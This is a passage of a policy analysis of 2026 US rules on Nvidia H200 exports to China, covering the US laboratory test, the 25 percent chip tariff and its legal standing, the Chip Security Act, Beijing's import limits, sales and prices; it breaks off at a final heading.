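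A more common explanation is that the test exists to bring the chips onto US soil, where the government can tax them. Tang and Tran's memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes the route through a US laboratory as a way to apply the 25 percent tariff (*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). Press reports had suggested this before the rule came out. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the chips would go from Taiwan to the United States for a special security review and then on to China. The Asia Business Daily relayed that report in *Nvidia Chips to Undergo US Security Review Before Export to China*, questioned how effective the review would be, and asked whether the route would settle the dispute over export taxes. Sri, in *Nvidia's China Shipments Hit New Hurdle As US Imposes Security Review*, wrote that officials were looking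 for a legal structure that would not look like an export tax.

The text of the rule fits this explanation. An American-owned laboratory in Taiwan could measure the same four figures without the chips having to cross the Pacific, but the rule requires testing inside US customs territory and keeps direct shipments from Taiwan under a presumption of denial.

Testing in the United States has modest benefits. BIS can inspect a domestic laboratory more easily, and each shipment leaves a customs record of what passed through and when. Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* presents the route through the United States as one of several measures against diversion and smuggling. But BIS could get much of the same information by making exporters report each shipment. The tariff better explains the choice of location. The test itself could still be useful for a future chip, or a modified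 version of an existing one, whose specifications are less well known.

The route may also deter buyers, since a stop at an American laboratory gives customers already wary after Beijing's public doubts about the H20 another reason to worry. Abdullahi, in *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, wrote that the sales depended on Beijing accepting the "unusual US routing arrangement". Tang and Tran argue more broadly that compliance conditions can raise counterintelligence concerns and so push a country towards its own chips, which would weaken the influence the United States gets from selling American ones.

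### Who receives the chips

A laboratory can certify that a chip is an ordinary H200 without knowing anything about its buyer, so a genuine H200 would pass the test even if its buyer had ties to sanctioned companies. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200 servers. As relayed in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), the company had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a firm on a US blacklist. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the investigation covered two such buyers, with ties to sanctioned suppliers of China's military.

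Licensing officers are supposed to catch such problems before they approve a sale. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster. If staff checked buyers less carefully as a result, testing the chips could not make up for it.

Tang and Tran also consider the licence conditions hard to audit once the chips are in China, because the United States has little leverage there. They note that companies can redirect the chips, that shell companies can hide who really benefits, and that Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military technology.

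Smuggled chips avoid the test because they don't go through the licensed channel. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Location verification is meant to curb smuggling by checking where a chip is after its sale. In the most discussed version, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a smuggler in Beijing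 could not make a chip seem to be in Singapore by delaying its replies. However, someone who extracted the chip's key could answer from another machine.

Tang and Tran report that early demonstrations locate chips to within a few hundred miles. This can reveal that a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre is operating in Beijing, but not whether it is in a company's data centre or a military laboratory across the city. It could also cause false alarms near borders. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but it appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips, which are newer than the H200.

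Location verification would therefore help most with chips that are sold to other countries and then smuggled into China. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes this smuggling as large-scale. Location verification would help much less with H200s sold legally to Chinese buyers. Inspectors at the data centre could learn more about those chips, if China let them in.

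The proposed Chip Security Act would require checks after export. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. The vote was 42 to 0 according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described it as a voice vote.

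The committee's version would give the commerce secretary a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism, which would not have to be a location signal, would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists periodic on-site audits, certifications by a US-based company that it still controls the chips, and ping-based location checks, and lets the secretary add other methods. The committee's version also accepts audits. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, sensibly objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that if audits are periodic and not random, a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

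The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, notes that Nvidia's staff put nothing in writing and that the company did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's existing software for Blackwell chips makes Foster's account plausible, at least for country-level checks.

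Nvidia has also campaigned against putting backdoors, kill switches or spyware in chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page in favour of the bill, replies that the bill forbids such features. But the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside an approved area), so a company could still add one voluntarily.

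The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Negotiators released the defence bill's text, which also includes two other chip-export bills, on 8 December 2026, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The defence bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day, and then to both chambers for final votes. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Congress was on track to pass it within days. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline, the Commerce Department would have until about the end of 2027 to impose the testing requirement.

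## The 25 percent tariff on H200-class chips

President Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on 14 January 2026, the day after BIS released its testing rule, and the tariff took effect the next day. It applies to a small group of AI chips and to machines that contain them. The proclamation does not mention China or export licences.

The tariff's official purpose is to reduce American dependence on foreign chips. The Commerce Department had told the president in December that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs, and that imports on this scale threaten national security. It recommended an immediate tariff on what the White House called "a very narrow category of semiconductors", with broader tariffs to follow.

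### Which chips owe the duty

An imported product owes the duty only if customs officers classify it under one of three subheadings of the US tariff schedule: 8471.50 (processing units for computers), 8471.80 (other computer units) or 8473.30 (computer parts). It must also be, or contain, a logic chip that falls inside one of two bands:

- TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500, with total DRAM bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 gigabytes per second
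- TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with total DRAM bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 gigabytes per second

The first band fits the H200 and the second fits AMD's MI325X. The table compares six chips with these bands and with the ceilings in the January licensing rule (TPP below 21,000 and bandwidth below 6,500). The chip figures come from the makers' specifications, except those for the H20, which are widely reported figures.

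| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Inside a tariff band | Under the licensing ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,919 | 5,300 | No | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

The law firm Gibson Dunn observes that the licensing rule and the tariff appear designed to cover the same chips. Both cover the H200 and the MI325X, but the licensing rule sets only upper limits, while the tariff also sets lower limits. An exporter who sent H100s or MI300Xs to China through an American laboratory would therefore owe no chip tariff, though the Chinese buyer would get slower memory. The volume cap for the H20, however, is zero if no American customer has bought one.

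Because the bands are so narrow, a small change to a chip could avoid the duty. If Nvidia slowed the H200's memory from 4,800 to 4,500 gigabytes per second, a loss of about 6 percent, the chip would fall just outside the first band and the duty would no longer apply. But BIS would probably notice, because applicants have to explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch. The volume cap is also based on US sales of a chip with the same specifications, so a version made only for export would have no allowance.

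The tariff probably doesn't cover bare chips either, because the Annex omits heading 8542, the tariff schedule's heading for integrated circuits. This matters little for the H200, which Nvidia supplies on boards.

### Exempt uses

The proclamation exempts seven uses, all of them in the United States:

- data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work
- repairs and replacements
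- research and development involving the chips
- use by startups
- consumer uses outside data centres, including gaming, workstations and cars
- civil industrial uses outside data centres, such as factory robots
- public sector uses

Some of these exemptions are broader than they sound. The Annex defines a "startup" as an "emerging growth company" under securities law, which can include a company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The commerce secretary can also exempt any other use that strengthens the US technology supply chain or the domestic manufacture of products containing chips. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, the filing guidance for the tariff, gives each of the seven uses its own code, which importers enter to claim a zero rate.

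None of the seven exemptions covers chips bound for foreign customers. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the tariff as applying to chips intended for customers outside the United States. That is its main effect, but it can also apply to chips used domestically. For example, an established company that installed H200s in a 20-megawatt data centre in Ohio could owe the duty unless it qualified under another exemption.

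An exporter might claim that the laboratory test is itself research and development, since the Annex's definition includes systematic study aimed at "greater knowledge or understanding of the subject studied". The claim looks weak because confirming figures Nvidia has already published adds little knowledge, and the chips are for use in a Chinese data centre.

### How the test and the tariff work together

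BIS would almost certainly refuse Nvidia a licence to ship H200s straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, which would avoid US customs. If the chips go through an American laboratory instead, the importer must file an entry on arrival and pay the 25 percent tariff, because no exemption applies. The proclamation rules out drawback, so the importer cannot reclaim the money when the chips leave the country.

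Importers cannot avoid the duty by having chips tested in a foreign-trade zone either. The binding text of the rule requires testing in the customs territory, which excludes these zones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule uses the broader phrase "in the United States", which could include them. Chips that stay in a zone therefore cannot get the certificate they need for export, and the importer owes the duty on any that leave it for a laboratory in the customs territory.

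### The duty on a chip and on a server

At a customs value of $30,000, the duty on one H200 is $7,500.

Suppose a hypothetical eight-chip server sells for $300,000, with $240,000 of that for the H200s and $60,000 for everything else. The duty would be $75,000, because the tariff applies to the whole article and not only to the AI chips inside it. A company could save $15,000 by importing only the eight-chip board and having the rest added in China. For many finished goods containing steel, the steel tariffs of March 2025 applied only to the value of the steel, according to the official notice quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

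The duty could also be far less than a quarter of what the Chinese customer pays, because customs value depends on which sale is used to set it. Nvidia's sale to a company in Shanghai is arguably a sale for export to China, not to the United States. If Nvidia imports the boards from its own contract manufacturers, the relevant price may be what it pays them. Customs law then adds the value of parts that Nvidia supplied to the manufacturer, such as memory, and of any design work done abroad. It does not add the value of design work done in the United States, which accounts for much of an H200's value beyond its materials.

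| Hypothetical import | Sale price | Duty on sale price | Manufacturing value | Duty on manufacturing value | Lower duty as share of sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 | $30,000 | $7,500 | $7,500 | $1,875 | 6.25% |
| Eight H200s on a board | $240,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | 6.25% |

A server maker that buys boards from Nvidia could not use the lower value so easily, because its costs already include Nvidia's profit margin. Faegre Drinker explains that if there is no usable sale price, importers work through other valuation methods in a fixed order. The proclamation sets no minimum value for an H200. The "25%" tariff Trump announced could therefore be from about 6 to 25 percent of the sale price in this example, depending on who imports the chips and from whom.

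### Temporary import under bond

Importers may be able to avoid the duty under chapter 98 of the tariff schedule, which contains special rules for goods such as returned products and temporary imports. Under the Annex, goods covered by the chip tariff remain "eligible for and subject to the terms of" that chapter. Subheading 9813.00.30 admits "articles intended solely for testing, experimental or review purposes" without duty if the importer promises to export them within a year, which customs can extend to three. The importer backs the promise with a bond, normally for double the estimated duty, according to eCFR's *Entry; bond*. For a $30,000 H200, the bond would be $15,000, which the importer would owe only if the chip stayed in the country.

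Customs officials read similar wording narrowly in a 2020 message about the steel and aluminium tariffs, reproduced by Baker McKenzie (2020). They wrote that chapter 98 treatment would still apply, but that they would assess Section 232 duties "independently" of it. Faegre Drinker argued in 2025 that newer proclamations had superseded that message. The firm also pointed to a clause that charges duty on the full value of one category of chapter 98 goods, which would be pointless if every category already owed full duty. The guidance for the chip tariff repeats the disputed wording without clarifying it.

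Temporary imports have a better claim to relief from the tariff than most chapter 98 goods. *CBP Publishes Updated FAQs on Section 232 Tariffs*, a summary by the customs broker Cole International of official answers about the metal tariffs, reports that goods subject to Section 232 can enter under a temporary bond if the bond covers the Section 232 duty. It also states that chapter 98 goods are "not exempt" from these duties. These statements can both be true if the bond secures the duty and the importer pays only if the goods do not leave the country. Goods facing anti-dumping duties already get this treatment, which a federal trade court upheld in 1995, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Internal Advice; Temporary Importation Bond (TIB); Anticipatory Breach* (1996).

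The importer must also declare that the goods are "not imported for sale". The H200s already have a Chinese buyer, but customs officials disregard a sale that serves only to bring about the export. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Ruling Request; eligibility for duty-free treatment as temporary importations under bond* (2023) refused the exemption for lawn mower engines because an American company would buy them and build them into mowers before export, whereas an H200 would leave in the form in which it arrived. The agency's *Request for a Ruling on the Importation of a Gas Turbine Engine* (2014) is a closer parallel. Rolls-Royce had imported an engine under bond to test it in Ohio before sending it to a customer in Kazakhstan. Officials did not object to that plan and ruled only on whether the company could temporarily swap a faulty part.

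Sampling is a bigger obstacle to the exemption. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Internal advice; eligibility of testing procedures for duty-free treatment* (2020) concerned blood glucose meters that a company imported from Taiwan, checked in Florida and exported in kits. Officials refused the exemption because the company tested only some of the meters in each lot. BIS lets laboratories test a sample, so by this reasoning a normal H200 shipment would not qualify.

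An exporter could avoid this by having the laboratory test every chip, which would save money if testing cost less per chip than the duty. A cheaper method might also work, since officials had earlier allowed duty-free entry for shoe leather when inspectors looked over every piece and sent only samples to a laboratory. They accept a visual inspection as a test if it reveals something new about each article, such as damage or a missing part.

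Testing must also be the main purpose of the import. It is hard to name another purpose for importing H200s bound for China, since BIS requires them to enter the United States only to be tested. If the government argued in a customs dispute that testing was not the real reason for the import, it would weaken its own case for requiring the test.

The glucose meter ruling suggests that the company consider a foreign-trade zone or a customs-bonded warehouse. Unlike a zone, a bonded warehouse is inside the customs territory. Importers can store goods there without paying duty, and they owe none if they then export the goods. The chip tariff applies to goods "entered for consumption, or withdrawn from warehouse for consumption", which does not include a chip shipped from the warehouse to China. If customs officials allowed a laboratory to test chips in a bonded warehouse, an exporter might satisfy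 the testing rule and owe no tariff.

The temporary bond and the bonded warehouse both look legally usable, though no published ruling appears to apply either to AI chips. Exporters may be deterred less by this legal uncertainty than by the risk to their next licence, which BIS could refuse if they used either option to avoid the payment for which Trump agreed to the sales.

### Import duty or disguised export tax

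In *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, HotHardware expected a tariff on imports to face less legal scrutiny than a government cut of the companies' sales. The Supreme Court held in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976) that Section 232 permits licence fees, as well as quotas, on imported oil.

The government can argue that the chip tariff is an ordinary import duty. It is due when the chips enter the country, and an American company that imports H200s for a non-exempt use pays the same rate. The government does not have to refund import duties when goods are re-exported. Such refunds, known as drawback, are a benefit that Congress created, and the steel and aluminium tariffs exclude them too. The Supreme Court has also upheld general taxes on goods that are later exported. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), it allowed a tax on the manufacture of a type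 of cheese, even for cheese made to fill export orders, because the tax applied to all cheese of that type.

The government's best argument that the tariff is not an export tax is that a US-made H200 would avoid it. If Nvidia had the chip made and packaged in Arizona, it could send it to a US laboratory and then to China without paying the tariff, because the chip would never be imported into the United States. An export tax would apply to that chip too. Exempting domestic production also fits the tariff's official purpose of bringing chipmaking to the United States.

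Challengers would answer that the H200s for China come from Taiwan, so in practice the charge falls on every one of them. They would ask a court to consider the two January measures together. BIS requires the chips to enter the country, and the proclamation then taxes them for entering, while its exemptions cover most of the large American buyers. In *Cornell*, by contrast, the same tax applied to cheese sold at home and cheese sent abroad. Trump had also openly described the bargain as a payment in return for the sales five weeks before he signed the proclamation.

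In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), the Supreme Court looked past the name of a stamp tax on export shipping documents and struck it down because it amounted to a tax on the exports themselves. The later Export Clause cases, *IBM* and *United States Shoe*, are similarly strict. A court that followed them could treat the H200s as already in the course of export when they reach the laboratory, since they have a Chinese buyer and an application for a licence to export them to China.

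The tariff is also open to objection under Section 232 itself. The law covers imports whose quantity or circumstances threaten national security, and the proclamation identifies the threat as US reliance on foreign chips. A chip that spends two weeks in an American laboratory before going to Shanghai does not add to that reliance. It enters the country only because the government requires the test, so calling the import a threat is odd. But courts have generally deferred to presidents on what threatens national security, and this finding would be hard to contest in detail. The Commerce Department had not published the report behind the tariff when it took effect, according to the National Law Review.

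The Export Clause claim looks stronger than the Section 232 claim, mainly because of what Trump said about the payment. The outcome is still hard to predict because none of these cases involved foreign goods that the government had required to pass through the United States.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the tariff is lawful. The Delaware lawsuit by two Nvidia shareholders would not settle this, because it seeks only company records. An importer could pay the duty and sue for a refund in the Court of International Trade, which hears most tariff disputes, but it would risk its future licences. Even if the importer won, the rest of the tariff would probably survive, because the proclamation provides that a ruling against one application leaves the others in force.

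The Supreme Court's February 2026 decision in *Learning Resources v. Trump* struck down the emergency-powers tariffs but not the chip tariff, which rests on Section 232. According to JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, Trump ended the emergency tariffs on 24 February, and the government had to refund importers. Prior Research's *The Tariff Week* (2026) cites an estimate of about $175 billion in potential refunds. That estimate excludes duties on H200s, and the Tax Foundation treats the Section 232 tariffs as still in force.

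The decision did not address when an import duty becomes an export tax. Challengers could cite it only for the more general point that the Court will read a tariff power closely even when the president invokes an emergency. The decision also removed a minor benefit for importers of covered chips. The proclamation had exempted them from the "reciprocal" tariffs imposed under the emergency law, and those tariffs no longer exist.

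### How much money the tariff could raise

The most specific public estimate of the tariff's cost comes from the American Action Forum, a think tank in Washington. Its paper *A Semi-semiconductor Tariff* puts the cost to American businesses and consumers at about $31 billion a year before exemptions, and perhaps $4 billion after them.

The calculation starts with US imports of semiconductors and related components, which came to just over $200 billion from January to October 2025, or about $241 billion for the full year. A quarter of that is $60 billion, but the Forum cuts the figure to $30.8 billion for "various offsets" that it does not itemise. It then applies the lower rates in US trade deals, capping the tariff at 15 percent for the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, and assuming that half of Taiwan's chips enter duty-free while the rest are taxed at 10 percent. It also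 treats about 85 percent of imports from Canada and Mexico as duty-free under the North American trade agreement. These steps reduce the estimate to $10.1 billion.

Finally, the Forum divides chips by use, such as computers, phones and cars, and guesses what share of each would qualify for an exemption.

| Scenario | Share of remaining imports exempt | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low exemptions | Close to 20% | $8.3 billion |
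| Medium exemptions | Just under 40% | $6.5 billion |
| High exemptions | Nearly 60% | $4.2 billion |

A further "very high" scenario gives $2.8 billion.

These figures greatly overstate the reach of the January tariff, because the Forum never applies the two technical bands. Most of its $241 billion is chips and components that the duty does not cover, whatever their use. The discounts for trade deals do not match the proclamation either. The Annex sets no lower rate for any country and adds the 25 percent to any preferential rate under a free trade agreement, so an H200 server from Mexico would be subject to the full duty. The estimate is more useful as a rough guide to the effects of a broad semiconductor tariff.

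Revenue from the actual tariff depends mostly on how many H200s and MI325Xs go to China and how customs values them. A shipment of 100,000 chips would bring in $750 million if each were valued at $30,000, or $187.5 million at a manufacturing value of $7,500. To raise even $4 billion a year, the government would have to tax about 533,000 chips at the higher value or 2.1 million at the lower one. The face-value estimate of $31 billion is close to the total raised in 2025 by all Section 232 tariffs, including those on steel, aluminium and cars, which the Tax Foundation estimates at $36 billion.

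Customs officials do not appear to have published a total for the duty collected, though they could calculate one because importers file taxable chips under a dedicated code, 9903.79.01. The head of BIS told Congress in mid-July that exports of H200s to China had been minimal, so the tariff can have raised little revenue from the China trade in its first six months.

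## H200 sales to China in 2026 and who bore the costs

Nvidia sold almost no H200s to China in the first half of 2026. By the summer, US licences were no longer the main obstacle, because the Chinese government was letting in far fewer chips than Washington had approved. Sales of licensed chips then reached $2.4 billion in the three months to late October, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November.

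### From the first licences to the November halt

Nvidia's data-centre chip sales to China were already "essentially nil" in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025), so the test and the tariff did not interrupt an existing trade.

Restarting sales took months. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but none had received any. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in mid-July the head of BIS still described exports to mainland China and Hong Kong as minimal. The list of approved buyers kept growing, and AsiaOne reported that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms had won US approval to buy advanced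 chips from Nvidia and AMD.

Little else is public about AMD's side of the trade. That account does not name the AMD model, and no MI325X deliveries to China appear to have been announced. AMD's known China revenue comes from the MI308, a weaker chip that the January rule was not written for.

Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China in the quarter that ended on 26 July. They made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or under $890 million, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) relays an August report by the Financial Times that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, according to the same article.

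Sales were much larger in the following quarter. Nvidia had told investors that its forecast assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed products there from its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H200 and the H20. *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Chips Sit Idle In Hong Kong* (Prior, 2026) gives a price of $27,000 per H200. If all of the revenue came from H200s at that price, Nvidia sold about 89,000 of them.

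Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, disclosed the figure on a 17 November call and said the shipments had stopped. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia had political reasons to stop the sales. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for them, had resigned as chief executive the week before, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* links the closer scrutiny of Nvidia's China business to his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Washington had issued new export rules the day before the call. On the day of the call, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones,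 said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The Chinese business outlet Caixin also judged the new management to be clearly more cautious about China in *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

Nvidia also had a commercial reason not to ship more H200s. About 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Adding to that stock would have achieved little, whatever the politics in Washington.

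### Beijing's import approvals

Even when the US has licensed a chip for export, China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, must approve each purchase before the chip can enter mainland China, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, the AI developer DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s. The chips were meant for training AI models. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference, which means running trained models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

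By August regulators were letting small batches into the mainland and telling companies they could send the rest of the chips they bought to Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip going there needs a licence and a laboratory certificate. But the city is outside the mainland's customs border, so chips can arrive there without Beijing admitting them to the mainland.

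Companies cannot easily use the chips while they are in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware. At the 700 watts listed on the H200's datasheet, 600,000 chips would draw 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

According to the reports, Beijing set its limits to reduce dependence on American technology and protect demand for Chinese chips. The distinction between training and inference is consistent with both aims. The H200 is particularly useful for training, especially with Nvidia's software, and Chinese chips have yet to match it. Allowing some H200s for training helps Chinese developers where domestic chips are weakest, while leaving more of the inference market to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

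Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, told Prior that the delay suggests China "does not view short-term advantages as decisive" and is confident that it can replace US chips in the medium term. The stockpile also fits a more cautious strategy. Hong Kong is close to mainland data centres, so Beijing could admit the chips quickly if domestic production disappointed. In the meantime, Chinese chipmakers keep their customers. Beijing has not published a policy that would show which interpretation is right.

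### Sales lost to US rules and to Chinese decisions

Four rough figures help to separate the effects of the two governments' decisions.

| Measure | H200s |
|---|---|
| Estimated Chinese demand | 2 million |
| US approvals, if ten firms could each buy 100,000 | 1 million |
| Expected Chinese import approvals, as of July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia's sales through October, at $27,000 each | At most about 122,000 |

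The last row combines the $2.4 billion quarter with the upper limit of $890 million for the quarter before.

The US and Chinese limits overlap, so the table does not show that Washington prevented a million sales and Beijing another 800,000. Even if the United States had approved unlimited sales, China's limit would have kept Nvidia's deliveries to the mainland below 200,000 chips. Lifting China's limit alone would have left room for about 800,000 more. On these figures, it was Beijing's limit that held back sales from the summer onwards.

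Until December 2025, US policy ruled out H200 sales to China, and some of the delay between January and May 2026 came from waiting for American licences. Responsibility for the sales lost after 17 November is hardest to assign, because Nvidia itself made the decision that led to those losses, under American political pressure and when Chinese approvals were already scarce.

All of the inputs are uncertain. Buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need, so actual demand may be well below 2 million. The limit of 100,000 chips comes from a report about ByteDance and Tencent, and other licensed firms may have smaller allowances. Beijing may also have changed its plans since July.

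The division also shows only who made each decision. China worried about dependence partly because the US had repeatedly tightened its export controls since 2022. Without those controls, China might have had less reason to keep the H200 out. But it has long wanted a domestic chip industry, so it might still have protected its own suppliers.

Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Nvidia's sales there had nearly disappeared by the autumn of 2025, before the United States allowed any H200 exports. Earlier American restrictions and Beijing's discouragement of H20 purchases caused most of the decline, although Tom's Hardware connects it to Beijing's later blocking of H200 orders.

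The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16.2 billion, about five times the most that Nvidia can have earned from licensed sales to China by late October. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia or its partners still owned most of them. In August, Tom's Hardware mentioned reports that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, which may be much of the same stock. The count of 600,000 could also be too high, since it comes from two unnamed people.

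### The loss in proportion to Nvidia's revenue

Even at their peak, licensed sales to China were a small part of Nvidia's business.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Licensed Hopper sales to China | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | None | 0% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | Under $0.9 billion | Under 1% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.1% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | None | 0% |

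Nvidia's $130 billion revenue forecast excludes China, according to *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026). Nvidia therefore expects to lose $2.4 billion of Chinese sales and still increase its quarterly revenue by $14.2 billion. The previous forecast also excluded China's data centres, and Nvidia then made sales to them, but this time Kress said outright that shipments had stopped.

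The loss looks larger compared with what Nvidia might have sold if neither government had restricted sales. In November 2025 Huang put the Chinese market for more competitive data-centre chips at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. Prior's figures give a similar amount, since 2 million chips at $27,000 each would bring in $54 billion (Prior mistakenly gives the total as $5.4 billion). Huang's estimate comes to $12.5 billion a quarter, or almost a tenth of the revenue Nvidia forecasts without China. Huang was arguing for access to that market, so he had a reason to estimate generously.

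Lost revenue also overstates lost profit when a company cannot make enough for its other customers. VectorShift's summary lists foundry capacity and memory among the limits on Nvidia's growth in late 2025, and in August 2026 Huang said that "unconstrained growth would be a lot higher". Nvidia could use some of the capacity and materials it no longer needs for H200s to make newer chips for customers elsewhere, but it cannot do that with H200s it has already built.

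Chinese companies are also still ordering other Nvidia products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export limits. Their combined list price exceeded $35 billion, or roughly $11,700 a card. If Nvidia delivered them evenly over a year, they would bring in almost $9 billion a quarter at list price, more than three times its best quarter of licensed H200 sales. Because the cards comply with the limits, they do not have to pass through an American laboratory, where the tariff applies, as the H200 does. However, these figures are for orders rather than deliveries, and Beijing could restrict these cards as well.

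### H200 prices before and after the tariff

Prices before and after the tariff are hard to compare because Nvidia had no licensed H200 sales in China before January 2026, and the only earlier prices come from an unofficial market supplied by intermediaries and smugglers.

By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000 at the exchange rate Caixin used in mid-November) for a server with eight H200s. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this price was about three times what it had been a year earlier.

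The tariff cannot explain most of that increase. Even if every server had entered the United States at its full price and the buyer had paid the whole duty, a 2 million yuan server would have cost 2.5 million. Many servers in the unofficial market probably never passed through American customs. AsiaOne attributes the higher prices to buyers turning to intermediaries because authorised supply was short. The figure is also one person's asking price, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

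A second price comes from a tender by Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on a US blacklist. On 21 October, the university named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $66,000) each. The tender result did not confirm delivery or give the cards' origin, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve*. The cards were the version that plugs into an ordinary server slot, so their price is not directly comparable with that of chips on an eight-chip board.

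Both figures are still far above the $27,000 that Prior gives for a licensed H200. A 25 percent duty would raise that price to $33,750, about half the price in the tender. A company with both American and Chinese approval could therefore pay the entire duty and still spend much less per chip than a buyer in the unofficial market. This suggests that import approvals, not the tariff, limited how many H200s these companies bought. The price gap does not show that they paid the duty, because Prior does not say whether the $27,000 includes it.

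### The bargaining position of buyers and sellers

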